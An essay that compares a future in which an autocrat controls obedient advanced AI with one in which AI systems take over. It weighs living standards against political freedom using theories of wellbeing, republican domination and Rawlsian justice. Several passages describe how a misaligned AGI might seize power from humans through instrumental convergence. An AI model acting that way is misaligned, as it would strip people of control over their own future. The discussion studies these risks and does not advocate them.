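# Living standards versus political freedom: judging a future in which an autocrat controls advanced AI

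## Two futures and two kinds of outcome

In an autocrat-controlled future, an autocratic ruler or ruling party holds decisive power through advanced AI that does what they want. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that nobody intended seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not humans survive. Researchers who study AI risk often list both as outcomes to avoid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, lists "a stable, global authoritarian regime" a few lines below loss of control, which its authors think would probably end in human extinction. Such a list doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than the other.

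Autocracy need not mean misery. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours counts extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, yet its *Extreme power concentration* concedes that AI might create so much wealth that people with no political say "could still be materially well-off", if the powerful chose to allow it. 80,000 Hours finds this plausible but not very reassuring. The hard case to judge is a future in which people live long, healthy, rich lives but can neither dissent nor choose who governs them.

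Takeovers also differ in what people lose to AI systems, and the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Under domination, the systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a decent life. Under disenfranchisement, humanity as a species no longer influences the direction of civilisation. Bales treats extinction separately, although it would also end humanity's influence.

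These terms also help describe the autocrat-controlled future. Its citizens live under domination even if the ruler leaves them alone, because domination requires only the ability to control someone. In the comfortable version, they are not incapacitated. Oddly, a world run on the whims of one dictator does not count as disenfranchisement. Bales defines the term for the whole species, and one human still has a say even though nearly everyone has lost theirs.

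How much that last point benefits the other eight billion people depends on which human is in control. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that human control could leave them worse off, because future AI systems may on average live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. It also acknowledges that heavier training for economic output could make later systems less nice than current ones, so the argument depends on a guess about how companies will train them.

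### Aligned with whom?

In the technical sense, AI is aligned if it tries to do what its controllers want, whether or not their aims are good, although in everyday speech "aligned AI" sounds like "good AI". If a ruling party wants a system to find and report dissidents, a system that does so reliably is aligned with the party, and one that refused on grounds of conscience would be misaligned.

AI companies already train chatbots to decline some requests, such as help with a weapon, however much the user wants an answer. In these cases, the chatbot does what the company intended rather than what the user wants. A government that controls the training can make these decisions instead of the company.

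In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung (2025) derive a dilemma from this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI superior to humans at virtually every cognitive task. They assume that AGI could dominate humanity if it tried.

Suppose first that the AGI is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its designers intended. Power and resources help with nearly any goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. The system therefore has a reason to take power from humans almost whatever its goals are, and by assumption it can, so there is a risk of takeover.

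If the designers succeed, the system pursues its operators' goals and is still strong enough to dominate everyone else, so its operators can use it to do that. The philosopher Simon Friederich writes that such a system "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Whoever controls aligned AGI could therefore misuse it. Alignment reduces the danger that AGI will dominate people on its own but raises the danger of misuse, because a planned dictatorship needs a system that follows orders.

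Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rightly do not think the dilemma is airtight. Some misaligned systems might have little use for unlimited power, either because they act on habits tied to particular situations or because their goals have an end point ("have fun tonight", as against "maximize pleasure"). With an aligned system, the outcome depends on the alignment target, the group whose goals the AI is meant to share. The interests of people outside that group carry no weight, so there is no limit to how badly they may fare. Nobody is left outside if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, but in the autocrat-controlled future the group is tiny.

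Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power, but not obedient enough for its owners to subjugate a population with it. Or it might be obedient enough for one catastrophic misuse and still be dangerous in its own right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung further distinguish static alignment, a match with the operators' present goals, from dynamic alignment, which holds as those goals change. A ruler who means to govern through AI for decades needs dynamic alignment, so the autocrat-controlled future assumes that someone has solved a rather demanding version of the alignment problem.

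How steep the tradeoff is depends on the technique and on who has access to the system. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its training method, in which a model's own feedback replaces human ratings, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". An outside user has to trick a model into misbehaving, but anyone who holds the model itself, such as a state that runs its own AI programme, can retrain it. All this evidence comes from language models well short of AGI, so extending it to a world-dominating system is an inference.

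### What the indicators measure

The comparison uses two kinds of outcome throughout. Material welfare means people's income, consumption, health and lifespan. Political freedom means the liberty to speak, organise and dissent, and a share in choosing and removing the government.

The usual indicators of material welfare are income per head, the poverty rate and life expectancy. Income per head is an average, so gains by a small rich class can raise it while most people's incomes stay the same. The poverty rate corrects for this by measuring the share of people below a fixed line. The common line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, adjusted for what money buys in each country, and 80,000 Hours put the number of people below it at over 800 million. Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if today's death rates at every age stayed the same.

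Political freedom has no natural unit, so its indicators rest on expert judgement. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores each country from 0 to 100, with up to 40 points for political rights (elections, parties, how government works) and up to 60 for civil liberties (speech, assembly, courts, private life). V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Gothenburg, surveys several thousand country specialists and combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its liberal democracy index covers the quality of elections and whether courts and parliament can restrain the government. Neither organisation measures whether citizens feel free or whether they mind a lack of freedom.

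The United Arab Emirates and Ghana show that a country can do much better on one kind of outcome than on the other. Ghana holds competitive elections, governments lose them and leave office, and Freedom House gives the country about 80 points. The Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties, gets fewer than 20. Yet income per head in the Emirates is roughly ten times Ghana's after adjusting for prices, and people there live some fifteen years longer. These averages somewhat overstate how well people live in the Emirates, since most residents are migrant workers, many of them low-paid, who arrive young and healthy and often leave before old age. Worldwide, rich countries are more often free than poor ones. The comparison shows only that prosperity without political freedom is possible, but the comfortable version of the autocrat-controlled future requires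 no more than that. China, the main test case, has greatly reduced poverty under one-party rule.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Whether a prosperous but unfree life is a good one depends partly on what makes any life go well. Philosophers usually sort theories about this into three families, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An engineer living such a life might have a large flat, excellent doctors and a healthy old age ahead of her. She can say what she likes about food, football and her neighbours, but the police will come if she criticises the government.

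Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On this theory, the ban harms the engineer only through her experience, for example if she lies awake worrying about a careless remark or is bored by censored newspapers. If she never thinks about politics, the ban does not harm her.

On desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. If the engineer wants to speak out and cannot, she loses something even when she feels fine. If she has no such wish, the reason matters. She may never have cared for politics, or she may have learned early not to want what she could not have. Philosophers call desires adaptive preferences when they have shrunk to fit what a person is allowed or able to have. Some versions of the theory therefore count only informed desires, those she would have if she knew the alternatives well.

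Objective list theory is the view that some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Knowledge, friendship and autonomy are often on the list. If autonomy or a share in self-government is on it, the engineer lacks something that is good for her, however content she is. But she may be doing very well on the other items. The theory does not by itself determine how to weigh a vote against years of health, and an objective list need not include any political goods.

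A second choice is whose lives to count. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total, counting everyone who will ever live. Future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small permanent shortfall in wellbeing can outweigh almost anything that happens to the present generation.

On a person-affecting view, we judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, usually those who exist whichever outcome occurs. The engineer and her contemporaries therefore count most. If humanity died out, the loss would be what happened to the people alive at the time, and the absence of the billions who would otherwise have been born later would not add to it.

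### The trade behind the question

The comparison has a practical use because people already cite one of these dangers when deciding how much of the other to risk. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for slower progress but again rejected a pause, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the main reason for this fear. Autocrats have always needed human enforcers, which limited how far they could go, and powerful AI may remove that need. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a stake in this conclusion, though that does not make the argument wrong.

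Some people go further and would accept a higher risk of AI takeover to keep an autocracy from leading. The logic fits in one line. Suppose that racing ahead lowers the chance of an autocrat-controlled future by $p$ and raises the chance of a takeover by $q$, and that a good future is the only other possibility. Then racing is worth it only if

$$p \times (\text{good} - \text{autocrat}) > q \times (\text{good} - \text{takeover}),$$

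where each word stands for the value of that future. If a takeover would be ten times as great a loss as autocratic rule, a cut of twenty percentage points in the risk of autocracy justifies less than two extra points of takeover risk. If the two losses are equal, it justifies anything under twenty. So the case for racing at the price of more takeover risk is reasonable only if the autocratic outcome is bad enough by comparison.

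People disagree about whether $q$ is positive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, partly for safety, because a country well ahead can use some of its lead for alignment work. Anthropic likewise favour a lead, of one to two years, and warn that a close race would push companies to skimp on precautions. But rivals also race, so a policy that aims at a long lead may produce a short one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says competition between countries "can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead". Some people want to race because they think superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if they are right, losing control of it is also more likely and would be more severe, since a system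 with such power would probably be an agent that pursues goals on its own.

The other half of the inequality, how bad the autocratic outcome would be, has received less attention. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post from April 2025, complains that prominent people "take as an axiom" that AGI under the US government would be better than AGI under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and asks whether anyone has written down a justification. *China won't win the AI race*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, raises the related doubt that if AI is far more likely to escape all control than to obey, perhaps the leader should be whichever government is more willing to slow down, even a repressive one.

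In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (October 2025), Oscar Delaney tentatively expects average welfare under such a regime to be fairly high, but thinks the future would still miss most of its potential value for lack of moral progress. Delaney judges this from "a fairly utilitarian perspective" and adds that the same future looks considerably worse to a reader who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

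## The case for putting living standards and survival first

Some people think that a comfortable autocrat-controlled future would be acceptable, or at least far better than an AI takeover. Few have defended this view at length. It turns up mostly in blog posts, a footnote and comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people who worry about AI argue with one another. Put together, the pieces make a fairly simple argument:

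1. Most of what makes lives go badly is poverty, illness and early death.
2. Advanced AI that does what its controllers want could remove all three, at a cost they would hardly notice.
3. A ruler therefore needs only slight goodwill towards people to remove them.
4. Most people spend little of their lives on politics, so losing any say in it would cost them little.
5. Most people would therefore live well in an autocrat-controlled future, whereas a takeover might kill them all.

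The case rests mostly on how little a ruler would have to give up to provide for everyone. Suppose AI makes the world economy a hundred times larger and one ruler owns all of it. One percent of that economy would equal everything the world produces today. If the ruler shared out that one percent equally, everyone would get today's average world income, far above the line for extreme poverty, and the ruler would keep the other ninety-nine percent. A commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* suspects that almost anyone would give away so small a fraction. The commenter points to dictator games, experiments in which one person divides a sum with a stranger who has no say, and people often give some away even though they get nothing in return. The commenter admits that nobody has run these experiments with a planet's wealth, and calls all this "more of a hope than a solution".

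An obvious worry is that the rich never feel they have enough. In the LessWrong debate about Forethought's post on human takeover, one participant observes that people in wealthy countries keep striving for more and share little with strangers. The participant suggests a standard model of this, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount and more is always better. But greed of this kind doesn't defeat the argument. Suppose the ruler also cares about the average subject's consumption, with a small weight $w$. He owns total output $Y$, gives a share $s$ of it to $N$ subjects and keeps the rest. He then maximises

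$$\ln\big((1-s)Y\big) + w\,\ln\!\left(\frac{sY}{N}\right),$$

and the best share for him is $s = w/(1+w)$. Total output has dropped out. A ruler who gives his subjects a hundredth of the weight he gives himself parts with about one percent however rich he gets, and one percent of a vast economy is plenty. The argument fails if $w$ is zero. If $w$ is negative, because he would rather see people suffer, then AI makes cruelty cheap too.

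### Who holds this view, and how firmly

The boldest version of this argument comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). He imagines that AI sets off a singularity, with millennia of progress in a few years, and still does what its owners want. Alexander sees no reason why Xi Jinping would then put people in camps. He thinks Xi interned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, out of fear of a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a singularity. He also thinks there would be too much wealth for anyone to care much about how it was divided. Any ruler who is "not actively a sadist" could let people enjoy it and enforce a few rules against violence. Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all clear this "low bar", and that the difference between them matters too little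 to justify reducing humanity's chance of survival.

He has reservations about this view. He calls the scenario unlikely and concedes that the condition about sadism is "doing a lot of work". In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he writes that the more important AI will be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. The two posts are compatible, since one can prefer free countries and still put survival first, but he is much less relaxed about dictators in the later one. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he is cheerful again, this time about oligarchs. He jokes that even if a few of them capture everything, "you'll be fine", because Dario Amodei has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate and the worst case is a moon in one of his galaxies, though the joke depends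 on this particular owner having already promised to give.

Oscar Delaney is more cautious. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* forecasts that average welfare would be fairly high, and Delaney gives several reasons. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the CCP, its leaders would have less to fear from protest. Small drones could stop anyone who attempted violence, so the police would have less need to control what people think and say. Superintelligent AI could also make central planning competitive with markets, or at least prevent disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation drive, which ended in famine. Delaney also notes the main objections, that entrenched autocracies have rarely loosened their control and that free speech may not be worth much if it cannot change anything.

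Delaney's reasoning about minorities is harder to accept. Delaney thinks nearly everyone in such a future would probably be culturally Han Chinese, perhaps because the state had brutally assimilated everyone else. Today's persecution would then count for very little in a sum over trillions of future beings. That arithmetic is correct on the total view, but it doesn't make the persecuted any better off. On a person-affecting view, the sum still includes the people in the camps but leaves out most of those future beings.

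Other people care most about who gets the wealth. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter expects the CCP to share the gains from AI more fairly than the United States would. The commenter says that decades of American productivity growth have enriched the ultra-wealthy while wages stood still. China lacks American free speech, but the commenter considers fair distribution "at least 100x more important". Taken literally, a one percent improvement in distribution would make up for the complete loss of free speech. The commenter doesn't explain where the number comes from and admits knowing little about Xi.

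A long reply in the same thread disputes the factual half of this. It grants that Xi has a real interest in equality, but points out that he opposes "welfarism", his term for generous public benefits, which he thinks would make people lazy. In downturns he has preferred to subsidise strategic industries rather than help households buy things, and he tells young people that hardship builds character. American voters, by contrast, could turn to something like a universal basic income quite fast if AI upended their economic position. Joseph Chu argues in the comments on Delaney's post that a nominally communist party is more likely to bring about "post-scarcity communism", but he too sees a danger that the party might keep the gains for itself, which would result in feudalism with the state as landlord.

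Some people remain undecided, often because they trust Washington little more than Beijing. In June 2026, a LessWrong essayist set out to test the assumption that China must not win and ended up ambivalent. As a citizen of an American ally, the essayist would probably still be happier with an American lead, but fears an oligarchy either way. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, commented on Delaney's post, describing being "pretty torn" and perhaps slightly preferring a CCP-dominated future despite a family history with the party. Dai worries that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West, and that Western subcultures might break away into space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules.

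### Is freedom only a means?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the most direct argument for treating freedom as a means. The commenter argued that dissent is valuable because it may lead to reform, which in turn may improve people's lives. On this view, if a government's AI makes lives very good anyway, dissent no longer serves a purpose.

A hedonist can accept nearly all of this but must still count how censorship makes people feel, including those who aren't activists. One participant in the 2025 LessWrong thread had gathered from talking with Chinese people that they must constantly keep the censors in mind, and thought this would be mentally taxing. Rulers also learn from dissent what is going wrong. AI could provide that information by monitoring how people fare, but this would help only if the ruler wanted to know.

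The argument fails on an objective list theory that includes autonomy or a share in self-government. Anyone who says that dissent matters only for its results assumes that neither good is on the list, which is the point in dispute. Delaney concedes this in the caveat about readers who value democracy for its own sake.

The fact that people spend little time on politics also does little to support this case, because things that take little time can matter a great deal. Most people spend only a few minutes of their lives getting vaccinated and an afternoon getting married. An autocrat's rules can also reach well beyond politics. The long reply about Xi mentions his bans on "decadent" entertainment, including video games and boy bands. Someone with no interest in elections might miss such entertainment every day.

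Some evidence suggests that people can be fairly content without political freedom. One of Delaney's commenters looked up the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. China scored 5.92, ahead of Mongolia (5.83) and Indonesia (5.62), which both hold competitive elections, and just behind South Korea (6.04). Taiwan was well ahead at 6.67. Chu replied that China had come first in a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos, but conceded the point when another commenter objected that Ipsos had polled only online and so missed much of the poorer half of the population. These countries differ in income and much else, so the scores can't isolate the effect of freedom, but they do make it hard to argue that life without it must be miserable.

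A defender could also concede that freedom is good in itself but insist that it is minor compared with health and income. The commenter who ranks distribution a hundred times higher does roughly this, since that ranking still gives freedom some weight. The position then no longer depends on hedonism, but it does depend on the weights, and nobody in these debates has derived any.

### Goodwill, spite and who counts

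In its post, Forethought challenges the assumption of goodwill. It argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may hurt people out of sadism or revenge, motives that Forethought thinks are less likely in an AI. Forethought concedes that a ruler who already has total security and abundance has fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.

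*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), whose authors include David Althaus and Clare Harris, reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries that gives some idea of how common the wish to hurt people for its own sake is. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent of respondents agreed with all three of these views: that people should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least one percent of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent did. If these figures are right, Dai's worry about eternal punishment counts against China rather than for it. Dai suspected that many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly. Harris replied that people who clicked at random would rarely produce this combination of answers, and that the result held even when the team included everyone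 who had failed the attention checks. Still, answers to an abstract question in an online survey are weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power.

The same essay also bears on Alexander's explanation of the camps. It attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements and regimes, and 16 percent to actors without a fanatical ideology. If that is roughly right, much of the worst killing had motives that wealth and security would not remove. But the classifications are the essay's own, made by non-historians, and fanatics also fear their enemies, so ideology and fear are hard to separate as motives. Althaus expects abundance to make ultimate values a larger source of conflict, because people will have less reason to argue about jobs and prices. Alexander partly answers this by saying that some ideologues and terrible people would fail his test, but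 that they "seem far away from the cutting edge of AI". That judgement was about the contenders of 2023 and doesn't cover the eventual successors of a ruler with decisive power.

Goodwill must also extend to the people whose lives are at stake. The person who started the 2025 LessWrong thread was neither American nor Chinese, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each power. One commenter feared that a party loyal only to its own ethnic group would kill everyone else, but offered little support for this extreme prediction. Indifference is a more ordinary danger. If a ruler puts a weight of one hundredth on his own people's welfare and zero on that of foreigners, he will give foreigners nothing, however rich he becomes. Another participant guessed that a Chinese AI might treat its values as right only for China and let other countries keep theirs, whereas Americans tend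 to regard their values as universal. But letting outsiders keep their values would not ensure that they had enough to eat.

A defender can answer that faint concern for strangers is common and enough. This is plausible for people the ruler hardly thinks about, but less so for people he distrusts. Chu notes that China punishes separatism severely but gives minorities who conform extra points in the university entrance exam. A ruler whose goodwill depends on obedience may care about most of the population and still give some groups a weight below zero.

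### Compared with a takeover

Someone can prefer autocracy to an AI takeover without thinking autocracy would be pleasant. In the debate about Forethought's post, one commenter argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that seizes power has unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. An opponent replied that no human has ever held that much power. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, the opponent said, and might have killed over 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he liked better. The first commenter answered that, beyond physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, such as love or fear, so even a tyrant would want to keep some of them alive, and the world can still improve as long as they survive. The opponent thought a dictator might well prefer the company of AIs.

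Anyone who accepts the case for living standards and survival has a strong reason not to race. Someone who rates a takeover at 0, an autocrat-controlled future at 95 and a good future at 100 should accept less than one extra percentage point of takeover risk in exchange for cutting the risk of autocracy by twenty points. One of Delaney's commenters similarly argues that although the Chinese government may be worse for welfare than most democracies, raising global tensions to beat it may still do more harm than good.

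Putting survival first doesn't clearly favour either the United States or China as the leader in AI. Delaney wants the United States ahead, partly because fewer people in China seem to grasp the risk from misaligned AI, and partly because a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both sides racing recklessly. The ambivalent essayist of June 2026 also feared losing control of AI but leaned towards China, arguing that a party obsessed with keeping power has its own reasons to stop an AI that might take it.

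## The case for counting political freedom as a major loss

Someone who values dissent only for the reforms it brings can give it up once AI provides what the reforms were meant to achieve. Political philosophers have offered three reasons to value political freedom even then. Freedom may be part of what makes a person's life go well. A ruler may wrong people just by having unchecked power over them, however well they live. Or justice may forbid a society to trade its members' liberties for wealth. The differences matter because years of good health can plausibly make up for a harm to someone's life, but it is much less clear that they can make up for an injustice.

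### Part of a good life

The idea that freedom is good for the person who has it owes much to Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz values autonomy, which he describes as being "part author" of one's own life. As Burra explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016), Raz cares mainly about lives that people have actually shaped by their own decisions, and he values the capacity to choose because using it is valuable. An autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, mental abilities such as planning, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

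Raz invents two people whose options are inadequate. The Man in the Pit has food but can never climb out, so he can decide only things like whether to sleep now or later. The Hounded Woman shares an island with a fierce animal and can think only about escaping it. Neither is autonomous, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all matters of life and death.

The engineer from the earlier example, who lives well but may not criticise her government, isn't much like either of them. She probably chose her profession, her friends and her home, and losing one activity among thousands hardly leaves her with inadequate options. But the ban does reduce her independence. Raz thinks coercion can insult people by treating them as unfit to run their own lives, even when it takes little from them.

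An autocrat can also take away much of a person's autonomy. In another of Raz's examples, someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys. The pianist might go on to a satisfactory life without music, but Raz still counts his options as inadequate, because he would lose his current way of life if he disobeyed. An engineer who would lose her career over one remark is in a similar position. Manipulation can violate autonomy without removing any options, which matters more if a ruler's AI can write a different news feed for every citizen.

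Even so, Raz's argument supports political freedom less directly than it may seem to. He grants that the symbolic importance of the vote may vary from country to country. He also argues that people need autonomy to prosper in societies like ours, which leave work and marriage to individual choice, but he does not claim that every good life in history was autonomous. Burra finds it unclear how liberties such as free speech make a life better through autonomy rather than in some other way.

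Raz also thinks that autonomy has value only when people use it for good ends, so a ban on cruelty to animals takes nothing valuable from anyone. A censor could exploit this by declaring that criticism of the party is evil. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects Raz's premise as too strong. Someone who accepts it can still ask the censor to show that dissent is bad, which is hard to do convincingly where nobody is allowed to argue the other side.

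The economist Amartya Sen gives political freedom a more explicit place. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he judges how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Sen remarks that even a very rich person who is barred from speaking freely or taking part in public decisions lacks something she has reason to value. He also argues that political freedom pushes governments to respond to people's needs, drawing on a comparison of China and India, and that people need public debate to work out what their needs are.

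Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the approach alongside Sen, lists ten central capabilities. They include a life of normal length, bodily health, play, and the ability to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, with protection for free speech and association. She argues that everyone should reach a threshold in each, and that more of one does not make up for a shortfall in another. By this standard, a bigger flat cannot compensate the engineer for her silence. Sen never endorsed a fixed list. He left the choice and weighting of capabilities to public discussion, which is a problem here because an autocrat-controlled future wouldn't have any.

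A hedonist will answer that none of this matters if the engineer feels fine. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the standard counterexample, the experience machine. Scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to write a great novel or make a friend while you floated in a tank. You could choose a lifetime of wonderful experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know they were false. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. If that is a good reason, a life can lack something important without the person noticing.

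The usual reply is that people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario, asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, roughly half preferred to stay.

That is far more than one would expect if people valued reality well above pleasant experience. But if they cared only about experience, it is hard to see why the other half would abandon a life they knew for one they knew nothing about. So the reply weakens Nozick's argument without rescuing hedonism. In any case, the machine gives us a reason to value something besides experience, but not politics in particular. An engineer who can't vote can still have real friends and write a real novel. But a censor does threaten her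 contact with reality if she ends up with false beliefs about her own country.

Desire theory also has trouble with people who have stopped wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made these adaptive preferences a standard topic, using the example of the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose the engineer has ten equally strong desires and the state frustrates two of them, to criticise and to vote. If she stops wanting those two things, she goes from getting eight of the ten things she wants to getting everything she wants. A theory that scores lives by the share of desires fulfilled then gives her a perfect score, though she has only given up. By this measure, a ruler could raise wellbeing by having schools teach children not to want to criticise or vote. A theory that only counts fulfilled desires avoids this false improvement,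 because she has eight either way, but it also doesn't count the ban as a loss.

Sen gives a real example of how far adaptation might go. In 1944, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine, widows and widowers near Calcutta answered a survey about their health. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows in that society were usually worse off.

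Desires that shrink this way cause a similar problem for the theory that being free means being able to do what you prefer. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) borrows Isaiah Berlin's objection that, on this theory, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison.

Desire theorists usually repair their theory by counting only informed desires. This helps with an engineer who has never seen a free press. It helps less if she knows all about elections and still finds them tedious, which isn't obviously a defect in her. Most desires adapt to circumstances, and nobody pities a man of fifty because he no longer wants to play professional football. Adaptation is suspicious when somebody powerful has removed an option and benefits when people stop missing it.

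For Raz, Sen and Nussbaum, a lack of freedom makes a person's own life worse or deprives her of something a decent life requires. Their views therefore allow trade-offs between freedom and survival, because an engineer who dies can't direct her own life either, and she loses all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities instead of one or two.

### The kindly master

A slave might have a kindly master who never whips him and lets him live much as he likes. The slave may even be better off than many free labourers. Pettit, who takes the example from a tradition that goes back to republican Rome, thinks the slave is still unfree because everything he does depends on his master's permission.

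Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) says that someone can interfere with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person who is choosing, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Having the power to interfere more or less at will is enough for domination, which becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. Pettit compares being dominated to being in a corridor where every door is open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them, so you can go through the door you choose only if he doesn't object.

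The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a political example that is closer to the autocrat-controlled future. An empire rules a colony without giving its people any political rights, but mostly leaves them alone. The colonists revolt and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. They now face more interference, yet most people would say they have gained political freedom.

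If Pettit is right, a ruler whom nobody can remove cannot make his subjects free by treating them well. He may tolerate his critics and pay generous benefits, but his subjects still live at his discretion. The aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is "to render him less of a master" rather than to make him a better one.

Pettit argues that a state stops dominating its citizens when someone who loses out from a decision, perhaps because the government builds a prison near her house, has reason to regard it as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile or indifferent will. She has such a reason only if citizens share control of the government, through elections, courts, a free press and protest. Under an autocrat, her loss is always the result of somebody's will. He could order his AI systems to enforce a constitution even against himself, and he would then dominate his subjects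 less, but they would still live on terms they had no part in setting.

Critics think unchecked power matters only as a sign that interference is likely. Goldwater (2020) describes several versions of this reply in *Freedom and Actual Interference*. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that a master's power makes a slave less free because it makes interference more probable. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson imagine wanting to paint their house white against a city ordinance. They argue that they should consider how likely a constable is to come, rather than worry about the bare possibility or wait until he knocks. Carter acknowledged in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008) that his earlier criticism had left unclear whether domination and likely interference are the same thing or two things that tend to occur together.

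The critics' view is harder on autocracy than it first appears, because much depends on which probability one uses. Suppose that in a given year there is one chance in a thousand that the engineer will criticise the government, and a 95 percent chance that the police will arrest her if she does. Her overall chance of arrest is

$$0.001 \times 0.95 = 0.00095,$$

or less than one in a thousand. But the police leave her alone because she keeps quiet. Carter and Kramer also ask what would happen if the slave stopped being subservient, and the same question about the engineer has an unpleasant answer. Goldwater goes further and argues that a law interferes with everyone it covers for as long as it is in force, just as prison walls confine a prisoner who sits still.

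So the dispute matters only if the ruler would tolerate dissent, as Delaney thinks a ruler who could never be overthrown might. If the engineer could safely say what she liked, the critics would find little wrong. Pettit would still object, because he thinks being under someone's power is a reason for concern in itself, however likely they are to use it.

The kindly master is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Pettit himself quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". People who recoil from the example may be thinking of auctions and whips, even though it includes neither. But a low probability of interference is hard to maintain for long. If each new ruler has a one in ten chance of being repressive, the chance that at least one of ten successive rulers will be is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. So someone who cares only about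 the probability of interference should still mind unchecked power, unless the first ruler can use AI to guarantee that his successors are as mild as he is.

Niko Kolodny, the critic whom Pettit answers at greatest length, thinks the deeper complaint is about being someone's inferior. He holds that officials can have great power without making anyone inferior if, for example, they use it for impersonal reasons, obey their own laws and answer to the citizens. He leaves open whether citizens need equal influence over government. His standard is more lenient than Pettit's, but a ruler whom nobody can remove doesn't obviously answer to anyone.

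Unlike a loss of autonomy, domination need not make anyone's life worse. Slaves are freer when their master is weaker, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they won't necessarily be better off overall. Their complaint is about the power another person has over them. Pettit accepts that there are other values, and domination comes in degrees, so survival could matter more than avoiding it.

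The complaint also gives no reason to prefer an AI takeover. The AI systems would dominate anyone who survived. If nobody survived, the domination would end, but only someone who wants as few dominated people as possible, and doesn't care whether anyone is free, would count that as success.

### Liberty before wealth

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, begins from the claim that a greater good for others does not make it right to take away some people's freedom. He proposes two principles for a just society. The first, which takes priority over the second, gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties, including freedom of thought and conscience, the right to vote and hold office, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

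Rawls (1981) argues in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* that a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties. It may not, for example, deny a group the vote on the grounds that they would block policies needed for growth. The rule holds even if the people who lose the liberty also receive the economic gains, as they would in a comfortable autocracy. It also holds if an overwhelming majority would like to accept that trade, so an autocrat can't justify it by pointing to his popularity.

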